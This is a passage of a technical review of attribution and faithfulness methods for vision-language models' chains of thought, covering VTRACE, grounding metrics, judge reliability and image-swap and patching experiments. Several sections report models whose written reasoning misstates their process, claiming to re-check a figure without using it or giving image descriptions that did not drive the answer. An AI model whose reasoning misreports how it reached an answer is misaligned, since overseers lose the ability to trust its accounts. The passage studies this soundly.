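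FlowTracer, from Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, looks for the words in the chain that carry information from the question to the answer. It draws a graph with one node per token and uses the average attention weight $W_{ik}$ as the strength of the link from token $i$ to a later token $k$. Many links lead to words that have no further effect on the answer. The method therefore computes how much of each token's influence can reach the answer, and rescales the links accordingly:

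$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

At the answer, $h$ is 1. If a token has a link of 0.2 to a word that leads to the answer and a link of 0.6 to a word that doesn't, all of its flow goes to the first word after rescaling. A token's score is the amount of flow that passes through it from question to answer.

Dong and colleagues tested the scores on grade-school mathematics problems by blocking attention to some of the tokens and having the model continue. Blocking the 20% of tokens with the most flow changed 45.9% of final answers, compared with 29.5% for a random 20% and 14.9% for the 20% with the least flow. The high-flow tokens were mostly punctuation, line breaks and recurring symbols. The test suggests that the model passes information through these positions, though a reader would probably find such a map unconvincing.

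### Two failures on images

Yuan and colleagues applied these methods to VLMs and found two failures. The first is that text outranks relevant image patches. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs in a photo, but neither information flow routes nor FlashTrace ranked any image patches among the top ten tokens. Answer options, punctuation and words from the question took up much of the ranking.

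The second failure is that tracing only a few routes misses evidence whose influence is spread across many weak ones. In a photo of an officer, the decisive evidence was the officer's cap, which influenced the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Out of 176 patches, the cap ranked 164th by its direct score and 51st by its strongest single route, but 2nd when Yuan and colleagues added up all the routes.

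One well-chosen example can't show how common this is, but Yuan and colleagues also measured how the image's share of the credit for the answer changes as longer routes are included. It was 0.7% for direct links alone, 1.6% for routes of up to two links, 6.2% for up to eight and 8.5% for all routes. The result therefore depends heavily on which routes are included, and these figures don't establish that 8.5% is the correct share.

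The criticism that earlier methods trace only a few paths doesn't apply to all of them. FlowTracer's $h$ covers every path to the answer, and so does the attribution graph proposed for text models in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025). Yuan and colleagues didn't include the attribution graph in their comparison.

### How VTRACE works

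Yuan and colleagues' own method, VTRACE, first scores the direct contribution of every token to every later token. In each attention head, token $i$ supplies a vector $f_i$ to token $j$ with attention weight $\alpha_{ji}$. VTRACE subtracts from $f_i$ the average over all input tokens of the same modality, giving $\tilde f_i$. It then measures how far the result points in the same direction as $\Delta_j$, the total update that attention makes to token $j$:

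$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\left[\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)}\,\langle \tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)},\, \Delta_j^{(\ell)}\rangle\right]_+}{\|\Delta_j^{(\ell)}\|_2}$$

The plus sign sets negative totals to zero, and $L$ is the number of layers. The subtraction removes what all patches have in common. For example, if two patches supply (10, 1) and (10, 3), subtracting their average, (10, 2), leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the large shared component no longer hides the difference between them. The subtraction may also remove some of the evidence when an answer depends on a property of the whole image, such as whether a photo is black and white.

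The second step adds up all routes. VTRACE divides $W$ by its largest entry to get $\widehat W$. The entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ in $\widehat W^2$ is then the sum over all two-link routes from $i$ to $j$, the entry in $\widehat W^3$ covers the three-link routes, and so on. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, the total is

$$R = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T-1}\gamma^\tau\,\widehat W^\tau = (I - \gamma\widehat W)^{-1} - I$$

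where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because links only run forward, so no route can be longer than the sequence. One matrix inversion therefore covers every route. The factor $\gamma$ can discount longer routes, but Yuan and colleagues set it to 1, which gave the strongest results.

Suppose that part of $\widehat W$ for the photo of the officer looks like this (the numbers are invented):

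| From | To "wearing" | To "badge" | To the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| "wearing" | – | 0 | 0.4 |
| "badge" | – | – | 0.4 |

The cap's direct score is 0.05. The route through "wearing" adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the route through "badge" adds another 0.2, for a total of 0.45. A patch of wall with a direct score of 0.10 and no indirect routes would rank above the cap by direct score but far below it by total. Counting only the strongest route would give the cap 0.2, less than half its total.

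Multiplying the links assumes that a word passes on what it received from the patch, which isn't guaranteed. The word "badge" might take its meaning from the cap but influence the answer only by marking the end of a phrase, and the route would still score 0.2. Walker and Ewetz, whose method makes the same assumption, describe their graph as an abstraction rather than a direct account of the model's internal computation.

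Their method also scales the links into each generated word so that they sum to 1, which keeps the total credit fixed. VTRACE doesn't do this, so its totals can grow with the number of routes. If the chain contained ten words like "badge", each with a route worth 0.2, the cap would score 2.05. A region that the chain mentions often may therefore rank above an equally important one that it mentions only once.

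VTRACE scores each token by multiplying the total from that token to the chosen output by 1 plus the total reaching it from earlier tokens. The score therefore also counts routes that only pass through the token. Because the model reads patches in order, later patches can receive from more tokens, which could raise their scores slightly.

The third step rescales the image scores so that image and text can share one ranking. VTRACE gets the image's share, $s$, from a two-player Shapley split. If $u$ stands for the token scores so far, it multiplies every image score by

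$$\lambda = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\sum_{\text{text}} u}{\sum_{\text{image}} u}$$

In the previous section's kitchen example, the image accounted for 1.5 of the 6 units of log-probability, so $s$ is 0.25. If the text scores add up to 9 and the image scores to 1, then $\lambda = (0.25/0.75) \times 9 = 3$. The image total becomes 3, a quarter of the new total of 12. The patches' ranking relative to one another stays the same.

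### Results

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks. They attributed Qwen3-VL-8B's complete responses to the input, then ran deletion and insertion tests on the image tokens alone and on image and text tokens together (the joint setting). These are the average areas across the six benchmarks:

| Method | Image: insertion | Image: deletion | Joint: insertion | Joint: deletion |
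|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowTracer | 0.563 | 0.397 | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| Information flow routes | 0.577 | 0.389 | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

A better method has a higher insertion area and a lower deletion area. In the joint setting, VTRACE's insertion area was 7.1% higher than that of the best other method on each benchmark, and its deletion area was 18.0% lower, an absolute difference of about 0.04 on both measures. On images alone, FlashTrace did no better overall than AttnLRP, which doesn't trace routes through the chain. FlowTracer had a lower insertion area than either, even though it covers all routes. Following routes is evidently not enough if the links are poor, and FlowTracer's links are plain attention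 weights.

VTRACE also led in most tests on three other models. One exception was on InternVL3.5-8B, where attention rollout had a slightly higher insertion area for the images in VisualPuzzles, a set of logic puzzles (0.622 versus 0.617). VTRACE scored about as well for wrong answers as for right ones, with insertion areas of 0.640 and 0.626 in the joint setting, so a good score on these tests is little evidence that the answer is correct.

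An ablation, in which the researchers removed one step at a time, shows where the joint result comes from:

| Version | Joint: insertion | Joint: deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting the modality average | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without summing routes | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without rescaling by modality | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Summing routes accounts for most of VTRACE's improvement. Removing that step lowers the insertion area by 0.140, while removing rescaling lowers it by only 0.008. Rescaling most directly addresses the first failure, in which text outranks relevant patches, but it adds little to these scores once VTRACE has summed the routes.

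The ablation probably overstates how much summing routes would help another method, because VTRACE's direct scores are weak on their own, with an insertion area of 0.470 compared with 0.536 for information flow routes. Yuan and colleagues also added the sum to information flow routes and report that it helped there, with the best results when $\gamma$ was around 0.5. FlashTrace's extra hops, by contrast, barely changed its scores on text. The two studies used different models, tasks and link scores, so this difference doesn't show that images need longer routes than text.

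Yuan and colleagues also used VTRACE in training, following a scheme that Dong and colleagues developed for FlowTracer. During reinforcement learning, the 40% of response tokens with the highest attribution scores got a weight of 1.5, and the rest kept a weight of 1. Qwen3-VL-4B's average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 65.27%, compared with 63.99% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 60.19% before training. Accuracy rose on six benchmarks and fell slightly on two.

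The gain is weak evidence that the attribution is faithful. Yuan and colleagues do not report a run that gave the extra weight to random tokens, although Dong and colleagues had found that random weighting made almost no difference in their experiments. Dong and colleagues also got most of their gain by weighting only punctuation and similar tokens. A score can therefore be useful in training without identifying the evidence the model used.

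### Faithful to the response or to the answer

The main tests measure the probability of the whole response, and the answer is only a small part of that when the chain is long. In the officer example, the cap contributes 0.5 to each of the two words and 0.45 to the answer, so its total for the whole response is 1.45, most of which is unrelated to the answer. The benchmark results therefore don't directly test whether a method can find the evidence behind the answer alone, which is the problem the example illustrates.

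A map can also be faithful to the text of a chain of thought that didn't determine the answer. In the earlier example of the blue mug, the model described the mug accurately but took its answer from the hint. Blurring the mug would make the description much less probable, so a map that highlights the mug would do well in the deletion test, even though the mug isn't why the model answered "blue". Using only the answer as the target, as Yuan and colleagues do in their case studies, reduces this problem but may not remove it, because the model can attend to the description while writing "blue" even if it would have given the same answer without the description.

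Yuan and colleagues suggest that VTRACE can also miss important regions that the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect. In one of four examples that they checked by blurring patches one at a time, it did worse than AttnLRP. This is a serious limitation for anyone using attribution to find out what a chain has left out.

Rescaling and evaluation also both rely on masking. VTRACE sets the image's share by replacing input tokens with padding and measuring the probability of the fixed response. The joint test measures the same probability and also replaces question tokens with padding. If a padded question makes the model behave strangely, the error affects both the map and its score. The small gain from rescaling could partly reflect this similarity between the two procedures.

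Newer methods avoid some of these assumptions. VTRACE discards negative contributions, so it can't show that a patch counted against the answer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each token in a text model a positive or negative score based on how masking changes the log-probability of the response. In tests that required finding a planted fact in a long text, it recovered 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace. For VLMs, *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) trains a small predictor that uses attention features to estimate the causal effect of image regions while the model is still reasoning. On four reasoning models, its estimates were about as faithful as those from exhaustive causal tests.

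A more direct test of the answer would hide the highlighted region, let the model write a new chain, and count how often the answer changes. Dong and colleagues' experiment on mathematics problems came close to this, because the model could still reach a different answer after they blocked the high-flow tokens.

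## Whether the chain of thought describes the image correctly

The methods in the previous section can show that the word "badge" influenced an answer, but not whether there is a badge in the photo. A chain of thought contains many such claims about the image, and researchers check them against the image, usually with the help of another model.

### From rationales to long chains

In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models with under a billion parameters on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that often include a picture. A text-only model answered 81.6% of the questions correctly when it answered directly, but only 69.3% when it first wrote out its reasoning, which they called a rationale.

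To find out why, they split the task between two separately trained models. The first writes a rationale $R$ from the question $q$ and the image $x$, and the second writes the answer $a$ from all three:

$$R = F_1(q, x), \qquad a = F_2(q, R, x)$$

Without the image, this arrangement scored 78.6%. For one question about whether two magnets would attract, the text-only version generated a rationale stating that the two south poles were closest to each other, so the magnets would repel. The conclusion follows, but the picture showed a north pole facing a south pole. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, 56% had a rationale with invented content like this. Giving both models features from a vision encoder corrected 60.7% of those cases and raised accuracy to 85.3%. Using a written caption instead of the features raised it only to 79.4%.

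The magnet example also shows why comparing a rationale with a reference text is a poor test of grounding. Swapping "north" for "south" reverses the answer but barely changes the word overlap. The text-only rationales already scored 90.7 out of 100 for overlap with the reference rationales, and adding image features raised this only to 93.5.

*LLaVA-CoT* trains a model to write its chain in a fixed order, with separate tags around a summary of the task, a caption of the relevant parts of the image, the reasoning and the conclusion. GPT-4o wrote the training chains. The model can also write several candidates for each stage, which a reward model scores. If no candidate is good enough, the model rewrites the previous stage, since poor reasoning may come from a poor caption. The tags make claims about the image easier to check by putting most of them in one place, but those claims can still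 be false.

Reasoning-trained models usually mix description and inference throughout a long chain, so errors can enter at any point. *HopChain* (2026) found that perception errors were the most common type of failure in long chains, and that the steps after such an error can still look coherent. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026), hallucinations were about five times as common in steps where the model reasoned by association as in its other steps. *When Slower Isn't Truer* (Fang, Cao and colleagues) found that models that reason at length are more likely to make up plausible details when the image is incomplete or misleading.

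### Checking each step against the image

Uppaal and colleagues ask a VLM judge to go through a chain sentence by sentence. The judge first describes the image in its own words. It then labels each sentence as a perception step or a reasoning step, and marks whether the image supports each perception step. The unfaithful perception rate (UPR) is a total over the whole dataset:

$$\mathrm{UPR} = \frac{\text{perception steps the image does not support}}{\text{all perception steps}}$$

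Despite its name, the rate measures grounding, and only part of it. The judge can check whether the image supports a statement, but not whether the model derived the statement from the image. If a model writes "the mug is white" because most mugs are white, the judge will still accept the sentence when the mug is white.

Suppose a photo shows a parked car. The ticket on the dashboard gives an arrival time of 11:40, a clock on the wall shows 13:50, and a sign gives a two-hour limit. The models are asked whether the car has overstayed. The correct answer is yes, by ten minutes. Two models might reason as follows.

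| Step | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The car arrived at 11:20 (false) | The car arrived at 11:40 |
| Perception | The clock shows 13:50 | The clock shows 13:50 |
| Perception | The limit is two hours | The limit is two hours |
| Reasoning | That is 2 hours 30 minutes | That is 1 hour 50 minutes (wrong) |
| Answer | Yes (right) | No (wrong) |

Chain A has a UPR of one third and the right answer. Its misreading doesn't change the answer because any arrival time before 11:50 leads to the same one. Chain B has a UPR of zero, but a subtraction mistake makes its answer wrong. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) calls this a process failure, meaning that the model extracted the evidence it needed but didn't reach the answer that follows from it. Scoring only the answers would suggest that the first model read the photo better, although it read the photo less accurately.

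Uppaal and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in real chains. They tested four reasoning-trained models, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions about images, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge. The table shows the results before and after a repair procedure.

| Model | Benchmark | UPR before | UPR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
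| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% | 2.3% | 50.7% | 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% | 1.4% | 41.3% | 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% | 3.1% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

Before the repair, accuracy was a poor guide to grounding. On MMVP, the most accurate model had the highest UPR and the least accurate model had the lowest. ThinkLite-VL made the fewest false claims about the image on MMVP, the benchmark where it gave the most wrong answers.

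UPR also depends on how much a model writes. If chain A included three more true sentences about the car's colour and surroundings, its UPR would fall from one third to one sixth, even though it would still contain the same misreading of the ticket.

### Rewriting only the faulty steps

In the repair procedure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet finds the first sentence that misdescribes something relevant in the image. The model that wrote the chain gets up to three attempts to rewrite that sentence, then continues from there. This cut UPR by more than half in every case. Of 5,532 flagged steps, the model fixed 2,096 on the first attempt and 1,219 on the second or third, but failed on the other 2,217 (40%). Uppaal and colleagues suggest that it probably lacked the visual knowledge to describe these correctly.

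Accuracy rose in five of the six cases and fell by 3 points for OpenVLThinker. MMVP has only 300 questions, so this is a difference of nine answers.

Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the detector rather than from better grounding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a stronger model that also receives the image, and flagging a sentence indicates to the smaller model that the claim is false. When a question has only two options, this can reveal the answer. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, ThinkLite-VL's UPR on MMVP fell almost as far as with Claude, to 2.1%, but its accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps, UPR fell only to 6.5%.

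### Finding small differences between images

A model can often guess the likely answer to a question about a single photo. *SPD-Faith Bench* makes guessing harder by asking models to compare two nearly identical photos. To make the pairs, an editing program recoloured, removed or moved objects in ordinary photographs and left the rest unchanged. Human annotators checked the pairs. Of the 3,000 pairs, 2,000 have one difference and the other 1,000 have two to five. The text gives no clue about which object changed, so a correct description is good evidence that the model used the images.

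For the pairs with several differences, the model first reports how many there are. The next prompt repeats the model's own number and asks it to describe them. GPT-4o then compares the $n$ claimed differences $c_i$ with the real ones $g_j$. The score, called difference reasoning faithfulness (DRF), is the share of claims that match a real difference:

$$\mathrm{DRF} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j \phi(c_i, g_j)$$

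Here $\phi$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a chair turned red, a cup disappeared and a dog moved. A model that reports that the cup disappeared and the chair turned blue scores 0.5. Leaving out the dog does not lower the score, so DRF, like UPR, penalises false claims but not omissions.

The benchmark covers 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier. These are the results for seven of them:

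| Model | Notices a difference | Names the changed objects (F1) | Claims that match a real difference (DRF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 92.5% | 69.6% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90.1% | 60.9% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.0% | 55.6% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7% | 62.8% | 40.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 64.5% | 51.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.8% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 31.2% | 26.1% | 23.4% |

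F1 combines the share of named objects that had changed with the share of changed objects that the model named. Even the best model got about 42% of its claims wrong.

The gap between the first and last columns is weak evidence for what *SPD-Faith Bench* calls "seeing but lying". Every pair in this part of the benchmark contains differences, so a model that always answered "different" would score 100% in the first column. The follow-up prompt also states as fact that there are, say, four differences, which encourages a model that overcounted to invent a difference.

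The first column is also hard to interpret because the paper defines it in two ways. In the main text, it measures whether the model notices any difference, while the formula in the appendix measures how close the model's count is to the true number. Five models score lower in this column than on exact counts, which would be impossible under the appendix formula.

When GPT-4o said an object had changed, an object of that kind had changed 74% of the time, but only 39% of the differences it claimed fully matched a real one. GPT-4o therefore seems to have often found the right object but described the change wrongly.

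For each pair with a single difference, the benchmark includes separate questions on whether the two images are the same and whether they are different. GPT-4o gave contradictory answers on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 23.0% on the easy pairs to 12.2% on the hard ones, but only because it missed more differences. It called 76.0% of the easy pairs and 90.1% of the hard pairs the same.

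*SPD-Faith Bench* attributes these results to the two failures described earlier, which it calls perceptual blindness (the model barely attends to the changed region) and perception-reasoning dissociation (it attends to the region but describes the change wrongly). The paper diagnoses dissociation by comparing the model's attention with a token activation map, but this comparison doesn't rule out a simple misreading of the image.

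The paper also tries to correct both failures without retraining. Its method, SAGE, increases attention to the image, weakens the layers that seem to override visual information, and favours words that become less likely when the relevant region is hidden. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SAGE raised DRF from 29.5% to 33.7%. The small gain suggests that the diagnosis is incomplete or that SAGE is a weak remedy.

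### The judge's own errors

Uppaal and colleagues compared their judge with two human raters on 300 chains. The chains averaged 5.7 sentences, of which about three described the image, and the raters found an average of 0.6 unsupported steps per chain. They measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is 1 when ratings match perfectly. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge, agreement was 0.93 on the number of steps that described the image and 0.69 on the number of those that were unsupported. Agreement on unsupported steps varied from 0.82 on MMMU to 0.56 on ScienceQA. An older judge, LLaVA-NeXT, scored 0.45 overall.

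These figures compare counts per chain. If the judge and a rater each find one unsupported step, they count as agreeing, even if they flagged different sentences. The raters were the paper's authors.

The evidence for the detector is more circular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified unsupported steps with an F1 score of 97.8%, but the reference labels in that test came from Claude 4 Sonnet, so the score measures only how well two related models agree. Because one of them chose the steps to rewrite and the other measured the result, some of the fall in UPR may reflect judgements that the two models share but human raters would not.

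*SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira et al., 2026) gave its judge more help by supplying a human-annotated list of the objects in each photo and their positions. It tested nine systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 899 questions about where things are. Depending on the system, 19% to 58% of correct answers had a chain of thought that scored 0.5 or less out of 1 for support. This share was above 39% for four systems that answered at least 79% of the questions correctly.

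On 198 items, the judge's scores correlated at 0.49 with human scores, while the human raters' scores correlated at 0.44 with each other. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a person, but people agree only moderately on whether a chain has enough support. A second judge, GPT-5.6, was stricter throughout but ranked the systems in a similar order (a correlation of 0.88), so such rankings are more trustworthy than the percentages.

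Sousa and colleagues call these percentages "shortcut rates", but that name overstates what the judge measured, because the percentages cover both chains that say too little and chains that make things up. Chains that scored exactly 0.5 typically only restated the question, so they may contain nothing false. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a rate of 39%, wrote chains about a third as long as the reference chains. InternVL3.5-8B, with a rate of 47%, wrote chains seven times as long as the references, including one that reached the right answer but contained invented details such as "near a body of water".

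Liu and colleagues, who study chains that include crops of the image, found that GPT-4o's judgments agreed less with those of human raters on relations between several objects than on single objects. In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 1,997 chains and asked 12 VLMs whether there was an error and of what type. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, got both right in 61% of cases. The 39% failure rate overstates how often a judge would miss a false description, because the planted errors also include wrong formulas and misunderstood questions, and a model that spotted the error but named the wrong type got no credit. The test doesn't measure false alarms because every chain contained an error.

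A judge may also fill in missing details in the same way as the model it is judging. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scientific charts with labels blurred so that nobody could recover them from the context. GPT-5.2 made up the unreadable content in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted uncertainty in 71%. A judge that tends to guess could accept a plausible label when it should report that the label is unreadable.

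### True statements that don't explain the answer

Even a perfect judge would establish only whether the chain's statements are true. The earlier chain about the blue mug has a UPR of zero but is still unfaithful, because its answer came from the user's hint.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar separation in medical VLMs. The models made claims about what the image showed in 68 to 74% of their responses. In 38 to 43% of responses, they made such claims but gave the same answer whatever the image contained. Some of those claims may have been accurate, but they can't explain an answer that didn't depend on the image.

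A chain can also be true but omit evidence needed for its conclusion. Suppose a third model is shown the parked car and writes, "The car is blue. The clock shows 13:50. The car has overstayed." Both perception steps are true and the answer is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow without the arrival time and the limit. Sousa and colleagues score completeness separately from support, which would catch the omission but not show whether the model read the missing facts without mentioning them or guessed.

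Conversely, if the model that wrote chain A did misread the ticket as 11:20 and worked from that time, its chain is faithful even though one step is false. The false step is useful to a reader because it reveals the misreading. Correcting the step would make the chain more accurate about the photo but would remove the evidence that the model can't reliably read the ticket without help.

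## Whether the model uses the image while it reasons

Long chains of thought often contain sentences such as "Wait, let me check the figure again." A judge that compares the chain with the image can't mark these sentences right or wrong, because they describe what the model is doing and not what the image shows. A reader has some reason to trust a detail more if the model did look at the image again, but not if it only repeated what it had already written.

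### Swapping the image

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested such sentences by changing the image behind them. They took 800 questions from four benchmarks, most of them mathematics problems with diagrams or charts, and used an image generator to make a second version of each image with a different correct answer. Five volunteers looked at 50 pairs each and found the relevant difference every time. The test has three steps:

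1. The model receives one version of the image and writes a full response, including an answer.
2. The researchers add a sentence to the end of the response in which the model says it will check the figure again, and replace the image with the other version.
3. The model reads the whole sequence afresh, with the new image in place, and continues writing from the added sentence.

In one geometry problem, the angle in the figure changed from 60° to 50°. The model's output described checking the figure, but its calculations still used 60°.

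A model that really checks should do about as well as when it sees only the new image. These are average accuracies over the four benchmarks:

| Model | Instruction-tuned: new image alone | Instruction-tuned: after the swap | Reasoning-trained: new image alone | Reasoning-trained: after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% | 46.6% | 76.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% | 61.8% | 84.9% | 36.6% |
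| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1% | 61.3% | 88.8% | 34.1% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% | 27.4% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3% | 29.0% | 79.9% | 19.6% |

The largest drop was 60 percentage points, for the reasoning-trained ERNIE model. Shi and colleagues describe reasoning-trained models as nearly three times as vulnerable as instruction-tuned ones. That ratio holds for the larger Qwen3-VL models, but it is about 1.8 for ERNIE and 1.6 for Kimi-VL. OpenVLThinker lost 21.8 points, compared with 19.3 for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Among the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL models in the table, the drop grew from 39 points for the smallest to 55 for the largest.

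Part of the difference probably comes from how much text the models write before the swap. When the researchers kept only the first quarter of the chain, the largest reasoning-trained model's accuracy on the MathVerse benchmark fell from 96.5% to 58.5%. It fell to 39.0% with half the chain and to 22.5% with the whole chain. The first half of a chain usually contains the numbers the model read from the figure, and the rest can build on those written numbers.

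The added sentence could also have put the model in an unnatural position, so the researchers tried swapping the image at points where the model had written such a sentence by itself. The largest reasoning-trained model scored 35.3%, about the same as before, and the instruction-tuned models did worse than with the added sentence. Even when the new image had nothing to do with the question, the same reasoning-trained model noticed the change only 36% of the time, so the similarity of the two images doesn't fully explain the low scores.

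Swapping the image partway through the reasoning shows whether the model follows the image or what it has already written about the image when the two disagree. In ordinary use the image stays the same, so relying on the earlier text usually does no harm. But the two also disagree whenever the model has misread the image, and checking the image again would be most useful in those cases.

### When the user asks for the check

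The same models can find the difference when a user asks them to. In a variant of the test, the researchers ended the model's response after the first answer and added a new user message: "Check the image again and re-examine." The image and the earlier chain were the same as before. The largest reasoning-trained model's score rose from 34.1% to 85.4%, and the 8B version's from 36.6% to 67.5%. The models can therefore use the new image even with the earlier chain in context.

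The effect of the user's message is less clear. Markers for a new turn without any message raised the largest model's score only to 37.9%. A line inside the model's own response warning of an "image hash mismatch" raised it only to 47.8%, even though that line nearly states that the image was swapped. The new turn may lead the model to solve the problem again from the start, in which case it would reach the right answer without comparing its old solution with the image.

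Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in attention to the image. In one layer of the largest reasoning-trained model, the attention score for the image tokens rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own sentence about checking, and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's request. They describe the first increase as negligible, which fits poorly with its size. In another layer, the score ended at about 1.2 in both cases, although accuracy was 34% in one and 85% in the other.

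Changing the attention weights directly gives better evidence. Doubling the weights on the image tokens after the swap raised the 8B reasoning-trained model's score from 36.6% to 54.8%. Too little attention to the image is therefore part of the cause, but the model still scored 21 points below its result on the new image alone.

### Attention and hallucination in long chains

Other studies look at whole chains instead of single sentences. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut chains into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark doubts about what the image shows and doubts about the reasoning. Doubts about the reasoning became more common towards the middle of the chain and then less common, while doubts about the image declined from start to finish. In the reasoning-trained Kimi-VL, attention also moved from the image tokens to the chain as the chain grew.

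Neither trend shows that the models use the image too little. Someone who solves a geometry problem also reads the figure first and calculates afterwards. The attention figures have a further problem. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) adds up the attention weights from the current token to all image tokens and averages the sum over the layers. Since attention weights add up to 1, the image's share can fall just because the text gets longer. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 256 image tokens and 44 question tokens, the image gets 85%. After 1,700 more tokens of reasoning, it gets 13%, though the model still weights all tokens equally. A falling share is also weak evidence for the same reasons as other attention scores.

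A model's errors are better evidence of whether it uses the image than its attention is. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight reasoning-trained models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on, using five perception and hallucination benchmarks. The reasoning-trained models hallucinated more on all five, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to the reasoning paradigm itself, not model size. But the reasoning-trained models differ from their base models in training as well as in chain length, and further training on mathematics could weaken perception even in short answers.

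Jin and colleagues held the model fixed and changed only the prompt. They asked 14 models without reasoning training to answer directly or to reason first, on 12 kinds of task. These are the average changes they report for six of them:

| Task | Change in accuracy with a chain of thought (points) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Questions about several images | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
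| Locating objects | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

On logic puzzles and algorithmic problems, chain-of-thought reasoning tended to help larger models and harm smaller ones. The study also found that five open reasoning-trained models scored only slightly higher than their original versions on average across tasks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 24.7 points higher than its original version on algorithmic problems. All of these models are well behind current ones, so the sizes of the effects may have changed.

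The pattern suggests that a chain of thought helps when most of the work comes after reading the image. To find where chains go wrong, the researchers split problems into steps that need the image and steps that don't. Models did about 20% worse on the steps that need the image, and success on those steps predicted success on the whole problem better than success on the other steps did.

### Copying the image into the text early

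The main reply to these findings is that a model may not need to keep attending to the image. *What's in the Image?* (2024) describes how information can flow from the image to the question, and from both to the words the model generates. The vectors at the question's words may therefore already hold what the model needs when it begins its response, in which case low attention to the image later would be harmless.

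Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on one-word answers, mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B. They ran the same question on two images with different answers, such as a photo and its mirror image for a question about left and right. Then they copied the vectors at the question's words from the second run into the first, a technique known as patching. If the answer changes to the one for the second image, the model was reading the image through the question. The restoration score measures how far the answer moves:

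$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{first}}}{p_{\text{second}} - p_{\text{first}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability of the second image's answer, measured in the first run after patching, the first run without patching, and the second run. If the probability of "left" is 0.1 on the first photo, 0.9 on its mirror image and 0.7 on the first photo after patching, the score is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

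For spatial relations, patching one layer at a time showed the information moving. Patching the image tokens changed the answer in the early layers, and patching the question's words changed it from the middle layers on. The researchers also patched all layers at once, and in separate tests they blocked attention along one route at a time. These are the results on natural photographs:

| Task | Answers that followed the patched question words | Accuracy change, final token blocked from the image | Accuracy change, question words blocked from the image |
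|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation between two objects | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position of an object | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

For the two spatial tasks, the model normally gets its answer from the question's words. To name objects, it normally reads the image tokens directly, but blocking that route did no harm because the question's words also held the information. The model still named 82% of the objects correctly when random noise replaced the image and the question's vectors came from a run on the real photo. Salazar and colleagues caution that blocking a route shows what a model can do without it, not what it normally does. The usual route can also change with the prompt. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied more on the question's words to name objects.

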